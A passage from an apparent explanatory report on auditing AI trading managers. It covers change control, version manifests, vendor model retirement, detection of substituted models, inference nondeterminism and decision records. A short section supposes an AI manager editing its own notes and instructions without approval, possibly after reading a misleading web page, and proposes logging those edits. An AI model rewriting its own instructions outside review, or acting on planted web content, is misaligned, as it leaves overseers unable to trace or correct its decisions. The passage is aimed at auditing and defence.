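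Knight had evidence of the fault before the market opened. From 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The firm had no written procedure for installing code on the router and required no second person to check the work. Staff therefore searched for the fault while orders were still going out, and in the process removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Those servers then started to run Power Peg too. A list of the code on each server would have shown at once that the eighth lacked the new code, whereas a release note would probably have listed it as installed everywhere.

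According to an SEC order of January 2025, an employee of Two Sigma, a US investment manager that trades by computer model, deliberately made unauthorised changes to 14 live models between November 2021 and August 2023. The employee did not have to release new code, because the models took some of their parameters, the numbers that control their calculations, from a database that the firm's modellers could edit freely. Staff had identified this weakness by March 2019, but the firm did not fix it until August 2023, after the changes had come to light.

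Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that had lost money. It probably had some record of the earlier parameters all along, because it could hardly have calculated those losses without one. Yet for 21 months, no check of live values against approved ones stopped the trading.

### What European rules require when a program changes

RTS 6, the EU standard on algorithmic trading, covers much of what went wrong at Knight. It requires an investment firm to test a trading algorithm away from live trading and to have a person designated by senior management authorise its release and any substantial update. Before release, the firm must limit the number of instruments, orders and venues the algorithm can use, and the positions it can take. A designated person must also review any material change to the live environment before it is made. The firm must tell traders, compliance staff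 and risk managers when a system's functions change, and validate its algorithms every year.

The European Commission's definition of the live environment includes databases and risk controls, so a change like the one at Two Sigma would need a review if it was material. The duty to record who changed what, when and with whose approval is narrower. It applies to material changes to "the software used for algorithmic trading", and a firm might argue that a number in a database or a note in an AI manager's memory is not software.

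RTS 6 exempts an algorithm from its testing and authorisation rules if the algorithm only decides what to buy or sell and people execute its orders by hand. The firm must still record material changes, because that duty has no such exemption. The exemption would not apply to the bank sale, because a VWAP program executes the order. A public fund that runs its own AI manager is not an investment firm, so these rules would apply only if the fund adopted them voluntarily or the law that governs it required them.

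Even a firm that follows RTS 6 may have only a list of changes. To work out which version was running at 10:14, an auditor would start from a known version and apply each later change in turn. If an entry were missing, every version reconstructed after that point would be wrong.

### When does a small change become material?

In its February 2026 briefing, ESMA defined a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Its examples include new decision rules, a different data feed, a change of outside supplier and the retraining of a machine learning component. ESMA also warned that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

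Suppose the AI manager learns every night from the day's trades. When staff last tested it, it cut the bank holding after a mild credit warning in 10% of runs. Each night's learning adds half a percentage point to that rate, and the firm retests the manager only if a single update moves the rate by more than five points. No update triggers a retest, but after 70 nights the manager cuts the holding in 45% of runs. If the firm had compared each new version with the last one it tested, it would have noticed a change of more than five points after 11 nights.

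On a cautious reading, the firm would have to retest this manager every night, because retraining is on ESMA's list. It could automate the test by running each new version on a fixed set of cases and having a person review any version whose results differed too much from those of the last approved one. But the cases would cover only situations someone had thought of. Knight could have tested every function it was using in 2005 without noticing that it had broken Power Peg, which it no longer used.

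Materiality is a reasonable test for how much review a change needs but a poor test for whether to record it, because the firm judges materiality before it knows the consequences. An auditor may later want to examine the very change that seemed too small to matter. Software can record every change automatically and leave people to review the larger ones.

### The version manifest

A version manifest identifies every component that could have affected a decision when the manager made it. The table compares the manifest for the bank sale with one for a test that the auditor runs six months later. All details, including the model name Orion-2, are invented.

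| Component | What to record | At 10:14 on the day of the sale | In the auditor's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Hash of the file, or the vendor's exact identifier | Orion-2, January release | Orion-2, May release |
| Prompts | Full text of the standing instructions | "Act on any credit warning" | "Confirm credit warnings with a second source" |
| Tools and surrounding code | Version of each program | News search returns full articles | News search returns summaries |
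| Memory | Copy of the stored notes | Includes a note that the bank once hid losses | Note deleted |
| Data sources | Supplier and feed | Ratings feed A | Ratings feed B |
| Sampling settings | Temperature and similar settings | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 0.7 |
| Serving software | Program that runs the model, its version and numerical precision | Known only to the vendor | Known only to the vendor |
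| Hardware | Type and number of chips | Known only to the vendor | Known only to the vendor |
| Risk rules | Limits in force | May cut a holding by 70% in a day | May cut a holding by 50% in a day |

A simple log would record both systems as "Orion-2, temperature 0.7". Yet the second cannot repeat the sale, because a cut from 3% to 1% is a cut of two thirds, which the newer risk rule forbids. An auditor who had only the model's name might conclude that the sale was a fluke, or that someone had tampered with the order.

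A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing a single character gives a different code, so the auditor can use the hash to confirm that a stored copy is the right one. Nobody can rebuild the file from the hash, so the fund must also keep the file. With a closed model, the fund has neither the file nor its hash, and it should state this in the manifest rather than leave the field blank.

The running system should produce the manifest just before each decision. A manifest that staff copied from the release plan would miss an error like the one at Knight, where the plan was right but the eighth server did not match it. When a manager runs on several machines, each machine needs its own manifest.

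### When a supplier changes or retires the model

Vendors offer some models under both an alias, which points to whichever release the vendor currently chooses, and a pinned identifier, which refers to one release and often includes a date. *How to Pin AI Model Versions So Your CMS Plugins Keep Working* (Digital Matters, 2026) applies this distinction to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A fund that wants a usable record should request the pinned version and store any version identifier returned with each answer.

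Pinning a model version does not hold constant everything behind its name. In 2025, answers from Claude and Grok changed while the models' names stayed the same. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Changes to Grok's system prompt visibly altered its answers on the social network X on three occasions, and its developer blamed the changes on rogue employees or a bad update.

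A vendor may also answer requests for an old model with a new one. *AI モデルの廃止・停止日の一覧（OpenAI・Claude・Gemini）*, a list of retirement dates on the Japanese site oaoage, reports that Google planned to send requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from 1 December 2026 and charge the newer model's price. If a fund logged only the model name it requested, its log would not show the change, although its bill might show the new price.

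Requests to other retired models fail. The same list sets the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 30 November 2026, 14 months after the date in its identifier and two months after the retirement was announced. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 量子位, reports that OpenAI scheduled the first release of GPT-4o for shutdown on 23 October 2026, after a little over 29 months. European order records are kept for five years, so an auditor who arrives in the third year could find a complete record of the order but no model to test.

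Fine-tuned versions are especially vulnerable to vendor shutdowns. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) reports that the October shutdown covered 17 model identifiers and the versions customers had fine-tuned from them. A fund that had trained such a version would still have its training data but not the weights, which the vendor holds. Training a newer base model on the same data would produce a different model.

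Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The models could therefore be run again, but the promise does not give customers access to them. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, that model was the first to go through the company's full retirement process, on 5 January 2026. Anthropic usually shuts old models down entirely, but it made an exception for Opus 3. The Decoder notes that Anthropic has made no similar commitment for future models, because the cost of serving models grows roughly in proportion to their number.

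Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, points out that Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights lasts only as long as the company, and suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights. An auditor may also need a fund's private fine-tuned version, which a promise about publicly released models may not cover, and the serving software, which is not part of the weights. OpenAI users have asked for an archive policy under which the company would publish GPT-4o's weights once it no longer develops the model.

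A fund can solve much of this problem by contract before it starts trading. ESMA expects a firm that outsources an algorithm to keep access to its data, test documents and records, and holds the firm responsible whatever the supplier does. For an AI manager, the contract could also require the supplier to report every change, store the exact version used for as long as the trading records are kept, and give the auditor a way to run it. Using an open-weight model avoids most of the problem, but the fund then has to run the model itself and may have to accept a weaker one.

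### Can an auditor detect a substituted model?

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) explains that outside auditors usually see only what an ordinary user sees and have no control over the prompts, the sampling or the vendor's logs. Researchers have still found ways to test whether the model served under a name is the one named.

The problem is common among resellers and hosting companies, which can save money by serving a cheaper model than the one they advertise. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier audits of endpoints, the addresses customers send their requests to. In one, 11 of 31 endpoints for the open-weight Llama models gave answers that differed measurably from the reference model's. In the other, 11 of 24 reseller endpoints failed an identity check, and the researchers found requests for GPT-5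 going to GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model.

The cheapest tests look for change over time. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour and recorded the log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest first tokens of its answer. These vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages:

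S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in two successive runs of 24 readings, and n is the number of tokens. If a token's probability falls from 70% to 40%, for example, its log probability falls by 0.56. The researchers flagged a change only when S exceeded 1 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

Over more than four months, the researchers flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 in open-weight models and none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. They asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly monitoring of a model priced like GPT-4.1 would cost about 14 cents a year. But only 23% of the endpoints the researchers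 could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, returned log probabilities.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues' method detects changes to a model using only the text of its answers. It searches for prompts on which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At the lowest temperature, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it varies between the two. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie, so that the model returns only one of them. The researchers tried the method on 131 endpoints and reported that it cost a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only tests.

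Neither method lets the auditor of the bank sale test the model as it was six months ago, so the fund has to run the tests itself, before and after the sale, and keep the results. If the results were stable all week, the auditor would have some reason to believe that the vendor's model was the same on the day of the sale as on the day before. A comparison of two 24-hour periods could still miss a fault that lasted half an hour. A detected change is also ambiguous, since new chips or serving software can produce the same signal as new weights.

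Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, describe a test that might work on stored answers, provided that the fund also stored the prompts and the auditor has the claimed model's weights. The auditor runs the claimed model over each answer and measures how surprising it finds the text:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

The method first adjusts for temperature, which varies among honest providers, and then counts the answers with z above 3. A few are normal, but many suggest that another model wrote some of the text. The researchers tested samples of 200 answers drawn from a mixture in which 10% came from substitute models. In 13 of 16 settings, the test detected the mixture at least 69% of the time. Its false positive rate was at most 7% for each of 26 honest endpoints.

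The test did worst when one release of a model stood in for the next, which is probably the substitution that would worry a fund most. When the previous release came from the developer's own platform and wrote long answers, the test detected it at most 7% of the time, even when it wrote a quarter of the answers. Two hundred answers is also far more than the handful behind one trade, so the method could cast doubt on a month of trading but hardly on a single decision.

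For closed models, Wang and colleagues test which tools a model chooses instead of what text it writes. They offer the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and record which it picks. With 20 such situations and 50 tries at each, the test told apart all 630 pairs among 36 models. When a host had added its own system prompt, the test's false alarm rate was 7%, compared with 67% and 53% for two text-based tests.

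The test is designed to be unaffected by changes to the system prompt. That suits someone checking whether a reseller is serving the right weights, but a fund's auditor also cares whether the prompt was altered. For a closed model, the reference is the vendor's own service, so the test cannot detect a change the vendor makes to that service.

### Switching between suppliers

A fund may use models from two vendors so that the manager keeps working when one vendor fails, as the live deployment in *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* did. If a decision takes three model calls and either vendor can answer each, eight combinations of models could have produced it. At 10:14, one vendor's model might have summarised the news and the other's might have chosen to sell.

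A manifest therefore needs more than a list of permitted models. The fund needs to record which model answered each call, why the software switched models, and any failed attempts. It also needs to record the settings again after a switch, because the same temperature can have different effects on two models. If staff tested each vendor's model on all three steps but never tested a mixture of models, nobody had tested the system that sold the bank's shares.

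Identifying the version that made a decision is harder when a gateway chooses the model for the fund. The fund would need the gateway's log as well as its own, and would have to trust that the gateway used the model it billed for.

### A manager that edits itself

Some AI managers write notes for later use or revise their own instructions. Suppose that at 09:52 the manager saves a note: "The bank's disclosures are unreliable; treat any warning as serious." At 10:14 it reads the note and sells. The next day it deletes the note as too harsh. Nobody has released new software, so a list of approved versions would show the same manager throughout.

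To recover the note, the auditor needs every past state of the memory. The software can save each edit as a new entry with the old text, the new text and the time, instead of overwriting the note. The entry should also identify the decision during which the manager made the edit and the material it had just read. If the note came from a misleading web page, the auditor could trace the sale back to that page.

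The four facts that RTS 6 requires for a software change do not fit these edits well. The time and content are easy to record, but the manager made the change itself, and often nobody approved it. Under ESMA's broader definition, the note would count as material because it may alter the manager's behaviour. A person cannot sensibly approve hundreds of notes a day. The fund could let the manager save facts freely but require a person to approve edits to its instructions or risk rules. An instruction could still be saved as a note without approval, such as "treat any warning as serious", but it should appear in the record of edits, where someone could find it later.

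### Proving that one version came from another

Suppose the fund fine-tunes an open-weight model each month and states that the April version is the March version plus training on 5,000 approved examples. Hashes can prove that the two files are the ones the fund kept, but not that the training used only the approved examples. Someone could have added others, perhaps ones that taught the manager to favour a friend's company.

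Training changes the weights in many small steps. In its simplest form, each step is:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The gradient is the direction in which changing the weights would increase the model's error on the current batch of examples, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. Someone with the March weights, the examples in their original order, the settings and the random numbers used can in principle repeat every step and get the April weights.

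Jia and colleagues built a method on this idea in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The trainer saves checkpoints, copies of the weights at intervals, and the auditor reruns some of the training segments between them. If the fund hid its extra examples in one of 1,000 segments, an auditor who reruns 50 at random has a 5% chance of picking it. Jia and colleagues therefore check the segments where the weights changed most. A careful cheat could avoid these checks by spreading the extra training thinly across many segments.

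Different chips also round numbers differently, so even an honest trainer who reruns the training may get slightly different weights. The auditor has to allow some tolerance, and a dishonest trainer can hide changes within it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues measured how small such changes can be in a model with half a billion weights. One step of ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights by a distance of 0.000013. One step of LoRA, which saves computing resources by training only a small set of added weights, moved them about 3,000 times less.

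Srivastava, Arora and Boneh removed the need for a tolerance in some cases. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the trainer calculates at higher precision than the model needs, rounds the results and gives the auditor a record of the close rounding decisions. They reproduced training exactly on three types of graphics chip. However, their largest model had 117 million weights, and leading models are thousands of times larger.

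Cryptographic proofs could let the auditor skip the rerun, but they require a lot of computation even for ordinary use of a model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues note that one such system takes several minutes to prove a single answer from a model with 13 billion weights. Proving a whole training run would take far longer because it involves an enormous number of steps. With the vendor's cooperation, a method called TOPLOC can verify with less computation that a particular model produced an answer, but it can't verify how that model was trained.

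A complete rerun is realistic for a fund that fine-tunes a modest open-weight model on its own computers, since it takes about as much computing as the original training. The fund should hand over hashes of the checkpoints and examples when it trains, so that it cannot invent a more favorable history later. For a vendor's closed model, neither the fund nor its auditor has the data, checkpoints or computing power needed for a rerun. The provable history of most AI managers would therefore begin with a base model whose training the auditor has to take on trust.

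## Why can re-running an AI manager give a different decision?

Running the AI manager again could give a different decision, even if the auditor has the exact version that sold the bank's shares and everything it read at 10:14. A language model's output depends on random draws and even on how busy the computer is. Many exchanges and trading firms run deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same inputs.

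### How an exchange replays its past

Regulators have asked the cryptocurrency company Coinbase for the exact state of a market at a specific microsecond years earlier. Yu's *How to Build an Exchange* explains how Coinbase's engineers can answer. A single program handles every order, one at a time, and the company stores the inputs in sequence. The engineers load a copy of the order book saved shortly before the requested moment, then feed the program the inputs that followed, up to that moment.

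An invented example with three inputs shows why this works:

| Number | Input | Bids waiting afterwards | Trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann bids for 300 shares at $50.00 | Ann 300 | None |
| 2 | Ben bids for 200 shares at $50.00 | Ann 300, Ben 200 | None |
| 3 | The fund's broker sells 400 shares at the market price | Ben 100 | Ann buys 300, Ben buys 100 |

Anyone who feeds these inputs to the same program in the same sequence gets the same trades. If they have a copy of the order book saved after input 2, they need to replay only input 3. But if the program processed Ben's bid first, Ben and Ann would buy 200 shares each. Coinbase therefore doesn't split order matching across several processors, which might finish in a different sequence each time.

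Signals and Threads' *State Machine Replication, and Why You Should Care* (2022) describes a similar system that Jane Street, the trading firm in the Indian case, built for trading directly with clients. One program, the sequencer, stamps every message with a time and a number and sends it to all the other programs. After a crash, a program recovers by rereading the day's messages from the beginning. A program that receives message 45 and then 47 can detect that 46 is missing and request it.

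An exact replay also needs the right version of the code. New code installed at Coinbase at first behaves exactly like the old version. Engineers then turn on the new behaviour with a message in the input stream, so a replay switches to it at the same point as the original run. An auditor of such a system would find the orders and the changes of behaviour in one sequence.

### Random draws and rounding

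The most obvious reason an AI manager's decisions vary is sampling. At 10:14 the manager drew "1" when "2" had a 20% chance. A computer makes these draws with a random number generator, which produces the same series of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. SGLang, a program for running language models, accepts a seed for each request, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). An auditor who has the seed can in principle repeat the draws. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draws, because the model then always picks the most likely token.

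Neither step is enough, because the probabilities themselves can differ slightly between runs. A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4, 4 and −1000, for which the correct answer is 8.

- One number at a time, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, adding the next 4 gives 1000 again, and subtracting 1000 leaves 0.
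- In pairs, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, 4 − 1000 is −996, and the two results add up to 4.

The order in which a real chip adds numbers can depend on other customers' requests, because a server saves time by processing many requests together in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a sum of four numbers. When the batch contains one request, the chip has spare processors, so it splits the sum into two pairs. When the batch contains four requests, a single processor handles each sum, adding the numbers one at a time. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers at a busy hour and a quiet one.

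Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) showed that a language model's output varies between runs mainly because the batch size changes. Whoever runs the server can do something about this. Engineers had often blamed processors finishing in a random order, but that explanation is mostly wrong for language models. Multiplying the same two grids of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics chip gave exactly the same result every time.

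### From one token to a different trade

Suppose the manager runs at temperature zero, and the sum above gives the score for "1" as the next token after "reduce the bank to". The token "2" scores 2. If the chip adds in pairs, "1" scores 4, so the manager picks "1" and the fund sells $1 billion of shares. If the chip adds one number at a time, "1" scores 0, so the manager picks "2" and the fund sells $500 million. By the square-root formula, the expected fall in the share price is about 0.8% for the larger sale and 0.6% for the smaller one.

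Real rounding errors are far smaller, so they change the choice only when two tokens are almost tied. But near ties can occur at many points in a long answer. Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed partway through a sentence about Feynman's birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

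Once two answers to the same request diverge, they seldom converge again. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again alongside other requests. The two answers to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most differed again almost immediately.

A re-run of the AI manager might differ from the original long before it places an order. One changed word in a news search could bring up a different article for the manager to reason from. Differences also build up from one trade to the next, because each trade changes the portfolio that the next decision starts from. *AlphaForgeBench* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) found that models trading directly on identical market data made completely different sequences of trades, even at temperature zero.

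One proposal is for the model to write a trading strategy as ordinary code, which a deterministic program runs. Randomness then affects only the writing of the code, so anyone can replay the trades exactly. The fund would lose some flexibility, because fixed code cannot take an unexpected news report into account the way the AI manager did at 10:14.

### What exact repetition costs

Thinking Machines Lab solved the problem by rewriting the model's basic operations so that each sum adds its terms in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. The new operations are slower because the chip can no longer use the fastest method for each batch. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

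SGLang adopted these operations and reduced the average slowdown to about 34%, by LMSYS's measurements. But its deterministic mode slowed every request in a batch, even if only one needed it. Gond and colleagues measured a 56% fall in output when one of 11 requests needed a repeatable answer. Their own system writes every answer the fast way, then checks only those that must be repeatable, in pieces of fixed size. If a token doesn't match, the system goes back to the last one that did and continues from there.

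Later systems have further reduced the slowdown from making results repeatable. Zhao and colleagues keep the batch size constant by adding dummy requests while the model writes its answers, which produced 15% to 324% more output than the fixed-order operations. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fast operations and fixes only the choices between them that would otherwise depend on the batch. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as a normal server, on average over each set of tests. The deterministic modes built into two popular serving programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.

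Xin and colleagues also tested a Qwen3 model without such a system, giving it 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of load. The wording of its answer changed on 790 problems, but the final result changed on only 33, or 2.5%. Most differences in wording may therefore be harmless, though a fund cannot tell in advance which ones will change a trade.

Even the slower methods would be fast enough for a manager that makes a few billion-dollar decisions a day. Control of the server is a bigger obstacle, because a fund can install one of these systems if it runs an open-weight model, but only the vendor can install one for a closed model.

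These systems also guarantee identical answers only on the same setup. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size at temperature zero. On one mathematics test, accuracy varied by up to 9% and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). Calculating with 32 bits per number instead of 16 largely removed the variation. The 2026 paper's method restricts the arithmetic to one standard operation, which gives identical results on different types of graphics chip. Without such a method, an auditor years later would need the same kind of chips as well as the same model.

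Repeatable trading agents are already possible. In *Who Should Be on the Panel?* (2026), researchers ran a trading agent's model on their own computers at temperature zero with deterministic serving. When they repeated runs weeks apart, identical prompts got identical replies in over 99.8% of calls. A decision that takes many calls is still less certain to repeat. If each call independently has a 99.8% chance of matching, a 50-call decision repeats in full about 90% of the time.

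### Tools that return new data

Even a perfectly repeatable model would give different answers if its tools returned different data. Six months after the sale, a news search for the bank might return articles about the fall in its share price, which the fund's own selling may have helped cause.

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), a study from IBM, distinguishes two kinds of rerun. In a live rerun, the agent calls its tools again, so the result reflects changes in the data as well as in the agent. In a controlled replay, the auditor supplies stored responses or a frozen copy of the environment. The auditor also has to reset anything the tools can change, such as the fund's holdings, before each run.

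A list of stored responses is not enough if the agent makes a request it didn't make the first time. In a follow-up study, *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) describes Claude Sonnet 5 handling the same data error three times. It used the same four tools in the same order each time, but worded one search slightly differently in the first run. That search found nothing, while the other two found a record of 50 earlier cases. An auditor with only the first run's responses would have had nothing to return for the search as worded in the later runs. A frozen copy of the whole database would solve this, but the fund would have to store much more data.

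### The same decision by different routes

An agent can repeat a decision without repeating the steps that led to it. *Replayable Financial Agents* compares 2,957 recorded runs on two synthetic tasks: reviewing suspicious transactions and handling errors in financial data. On the error-handling task, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs for 84% of the 50 cases, but used the same tools in the same order for only 26%.

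Some of these differences would matter to an auditor. In one case, a trade had a negative price, and all three runs ended with a decision to quarantine the record, but only one run also called the tool for referring the case to a person. Conversely, on three of the transaction cases, the open-weight model GPT-OSS used the same tools in the same order every time but changed its decision.

Weaknesses in the study's logs make the agreement on decisions less certain. If the software couldn't find a valid decision in an answer, it filled in a default decision. The logs don't record where this happened, so some of the matching decisions may be defaults. The logs also listed a temperature of zero for the Claude models, although the requests had left the temperature out and the vendor's default applied. An auditor who relied on that entry would rerun the agent at the wrong temperature.

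The number of runs also affects how consistent an agent appears. Suppose a manager independently chooses to sell in 90% of runs and to hold in 10%. The chance that all k runs agree is:

P = 0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ

For the same manager, this gives 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. Khatchadourian tested models on vendors' servers three times per case and models on local computers eight times, so their scores aren't directly comparable. One small local model, Qwen 2.5 7B, still repeated both its decision and its tool sequence in all eight runs of every transaction case.

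*DFAH-Bench* tested newer models in July 2026 and also recorded each tool's inputs and results. For GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, an average of 94% to 95% of the runs of a case gave the most common decision for that case. Only 45% to 52% followed the most common path, counting tool inputs and results. With three runs per case, this figure cannot fall below 33%, so the paths varied a great deal. Because the earlier study used a different measure, the two sets of figures cannot show whether agents have become more consistent.

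Agreement between records also does not show whether they are complete. Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from every record in a set of 48 runs, and the records still agreed perfectly.

How consistently an agent chooses also depends on its model. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) replayed 416 situations from live trading with several leading models. It found no measurable difference in decision quality, but some model families repeated their choices much more consistently than others. A fund choosing between two equally good models could reasonably prefer the more consistent one, because its decisions would be easier to audit.

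### Four kinds of replay

"Replay" can mean four different things, and each answers a different question about the bank sale.

| Kind | What the auditor does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Playback | Steps through the recorded decision without running the model again | What did the manager read, request and order, and in what sequence? |
| Exact re-execution | Runs the same system on the same inputs and checks that every output is identical | Do the recorded inputs and settings account for the decision? |
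| Repeated replay | Runs the system many times on the recorded inputs | How often does the manager choose to cut the holding to 1%? |
| Counterfactual replay | Does the same with one input or component changed | How much did the credit warning affect the decision? |

Playback needs only the record, so it works even after a vendor has retired the model. The auditor can also exactly rerun the ordinary software around the model, such as the risk checks and the program that creates orders, if the fund stores each of the model's answers as a numbered input, as an exchange stores orders. Feeding in those answers would show whether the software correctly turned "reduce the bank to 1%" into an order for 20 million shares.

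Re-running a decision exactly requires the original model, the seed and a deterministic server. A match is good evidence that the record contains everything that shaped the decision. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because someone may have altered the record, the fund may have failed to store a note, or the server may have rounded differently. Showing that a particular model produced a particular output is a separate problem.

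A match also doesn't show how close the decision was. If "1" narrowly beat "2", a deterministic server will choose "1" every time, and the manager will look more certain than it was. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against making deterministic answers a goal at all. That goes too far for a fund that needs to check its records, but an auditor who wants to know what else the manager might have done has to let the draws vary. Repeated replay does this, although the auditor then needs statistics to get from the counts to a conclusion about one past decision.

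Counterfactual replay comes closest to explaining why the manager sold. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) changes one step of an agent's run, lets the agent continue from there many times, and measures how the mix of outcomes shifts. The decision to take a harmful action is usually made at an earlier step than the one that carries it out. In the bank sale, the order went out at 10:14, but the manager may in effect have decided to sell when it summarised the news at 9:30.

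One run with the credit warning and one without it would not be enough to show whether the warning caused the sale. Suppose the manager sells in 70% of runs whether or not it receives the warning. There is a 21% chance that it sells in the run with the warning and holds in the run without it, and the auditor would then wrongly conclude that the warning had caused the sale.

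## What must be recorded for each decision of an AI manager?

An auditor can replay the bank sale only from what the fund stored on the day, so the fund must choose what to keep before anyone knows which decisions will matter. The decision record is everything the fund stores about one decision: the inputs, model calls, tool results, outputs, checks and resulting orders.

Research systems offer a starting list of what to record. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) describes TradeArena, a test environment for trading agents that saves the observations, signals, decisions, risk reports, orders, executions, and portfolio and memory events of every run. A live fund also needs the version manifest, failed attempts, staff actions and a link to the broker's records.

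The table shows such a record for the bank sale, with invented details. The last column shows which of the investigator's four questions each field helps answer: what the market was doing, who acted, which version was running and what information it had, and why the decision was made.

| Field | Entry for the bank sale | Helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Decision number and trigger | Decision 412, started by a credit warning | Who acted |
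| Inputs and their times | Credit warning published 10:02, received 10:06, read 10:11 | Information, why |
| Version manifest | Orion-2, January release, and every other component | Version |
| Model calls | 40 calls, each with its full input, settings and reply | Information, why |
| Tool results | Prices, holdings and news as the tools returned them | Information, why |
| Retries and errors | Two news searches timed out; one reply failed a format check | Information, why |
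| Rejected alternatives | Hold at 3%; cut to 2% | Why |
| Risk checks | Cut of 67% against a daily limit of 70%: passed | Who acted, why |
| Human interventions | None; the order needed no approval | Who acted |
| Order links | Decision 412, parent order P1, child order C1 and the rest | Market, who acted |

### What the manager knew, and when

Each input needs three timestamps: when the source published it, when the fund received it and when the model read it. If the credit warning had reached the fund at 10:20, it could not have caused the sale, but an auditor who knew only that it was published at 10:02 would think it could have.

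Suppliers also correct their data. Suppose the ratings feed reported the bank's bad loans as 9% of its lending at 10:06 and corrected the figure to 6% at 11:30. If the fund's database keeps only the latest value, the auditor will find 6% and the sale will look rash. The fund should therefore save each value as it arrived and add any correction as a new entry.

The model may have been working from a summary by 10:14, so the fund also has to store the exact text it sent to the model in each call.

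That text may contain old and new versions of the same fact. Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Before Profitable*, studied this problem with QuantHarness, a system in which a language model turns a written request into a tested trading strategy. In 30 tasks, they gave the model a history that mixed accepted, superseded and rejected choices of data. In 11 of those tasks, the resulting strategy used a superseded or rejected choice. When the software passed on only the accepted choice, none did. An auditor who finds two credit ratings in the manager's input therefore needs to know which was in force, since the manager may have acted on the other.

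### Calls, retries and rejected options

For each model call, the record needs the complete input, the settings, the random seed if there was one, the full reply, the model version the vendor reported, and the start and finish times. If one model call led to another, the record should link them. For each tool call, the record needs the exact request the model produced and the response before any software shortened it.

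Failed calls matter because retries can change the decision. Suppose the model answers "sell" half the time and "hold" half the time. The software rejects 40% of the "hold" replies because of a formatting fault, accepts every "sell" reply, and asks again after each rejection. The chance that the fund ends up selling is:

P(sell) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 62.5%

If the fund stores only the accepted replies, an auditor will conclude that the model favoured selling, when a formatting fault caused the tilt.

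Software can also replace an answer without recording that it did so. The logs in Khatchadourian's IBM study did not mark where the software had filled in a default decision. Mao and colleagues found a similar gap in one of QuantHarness's strategies. The request allowed the strategy to ignore its industry limits when industry labels were missing, as long as it reported doing so. The program could detect missing labels but had no step to record that they were missing.

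The record should distinguish between two kinds of rejected alternatives. If the software asked for three separate plans and scored them, the plans and scores are events, and the record should include all of them. But a statement in the manager's reply, such as "I considered holding", may not describe anything that affected the outcome. If the server returns token probabilities, the fund can also store those to show how likely the manager was to choose 2% instead of 1%.

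### Checks and people

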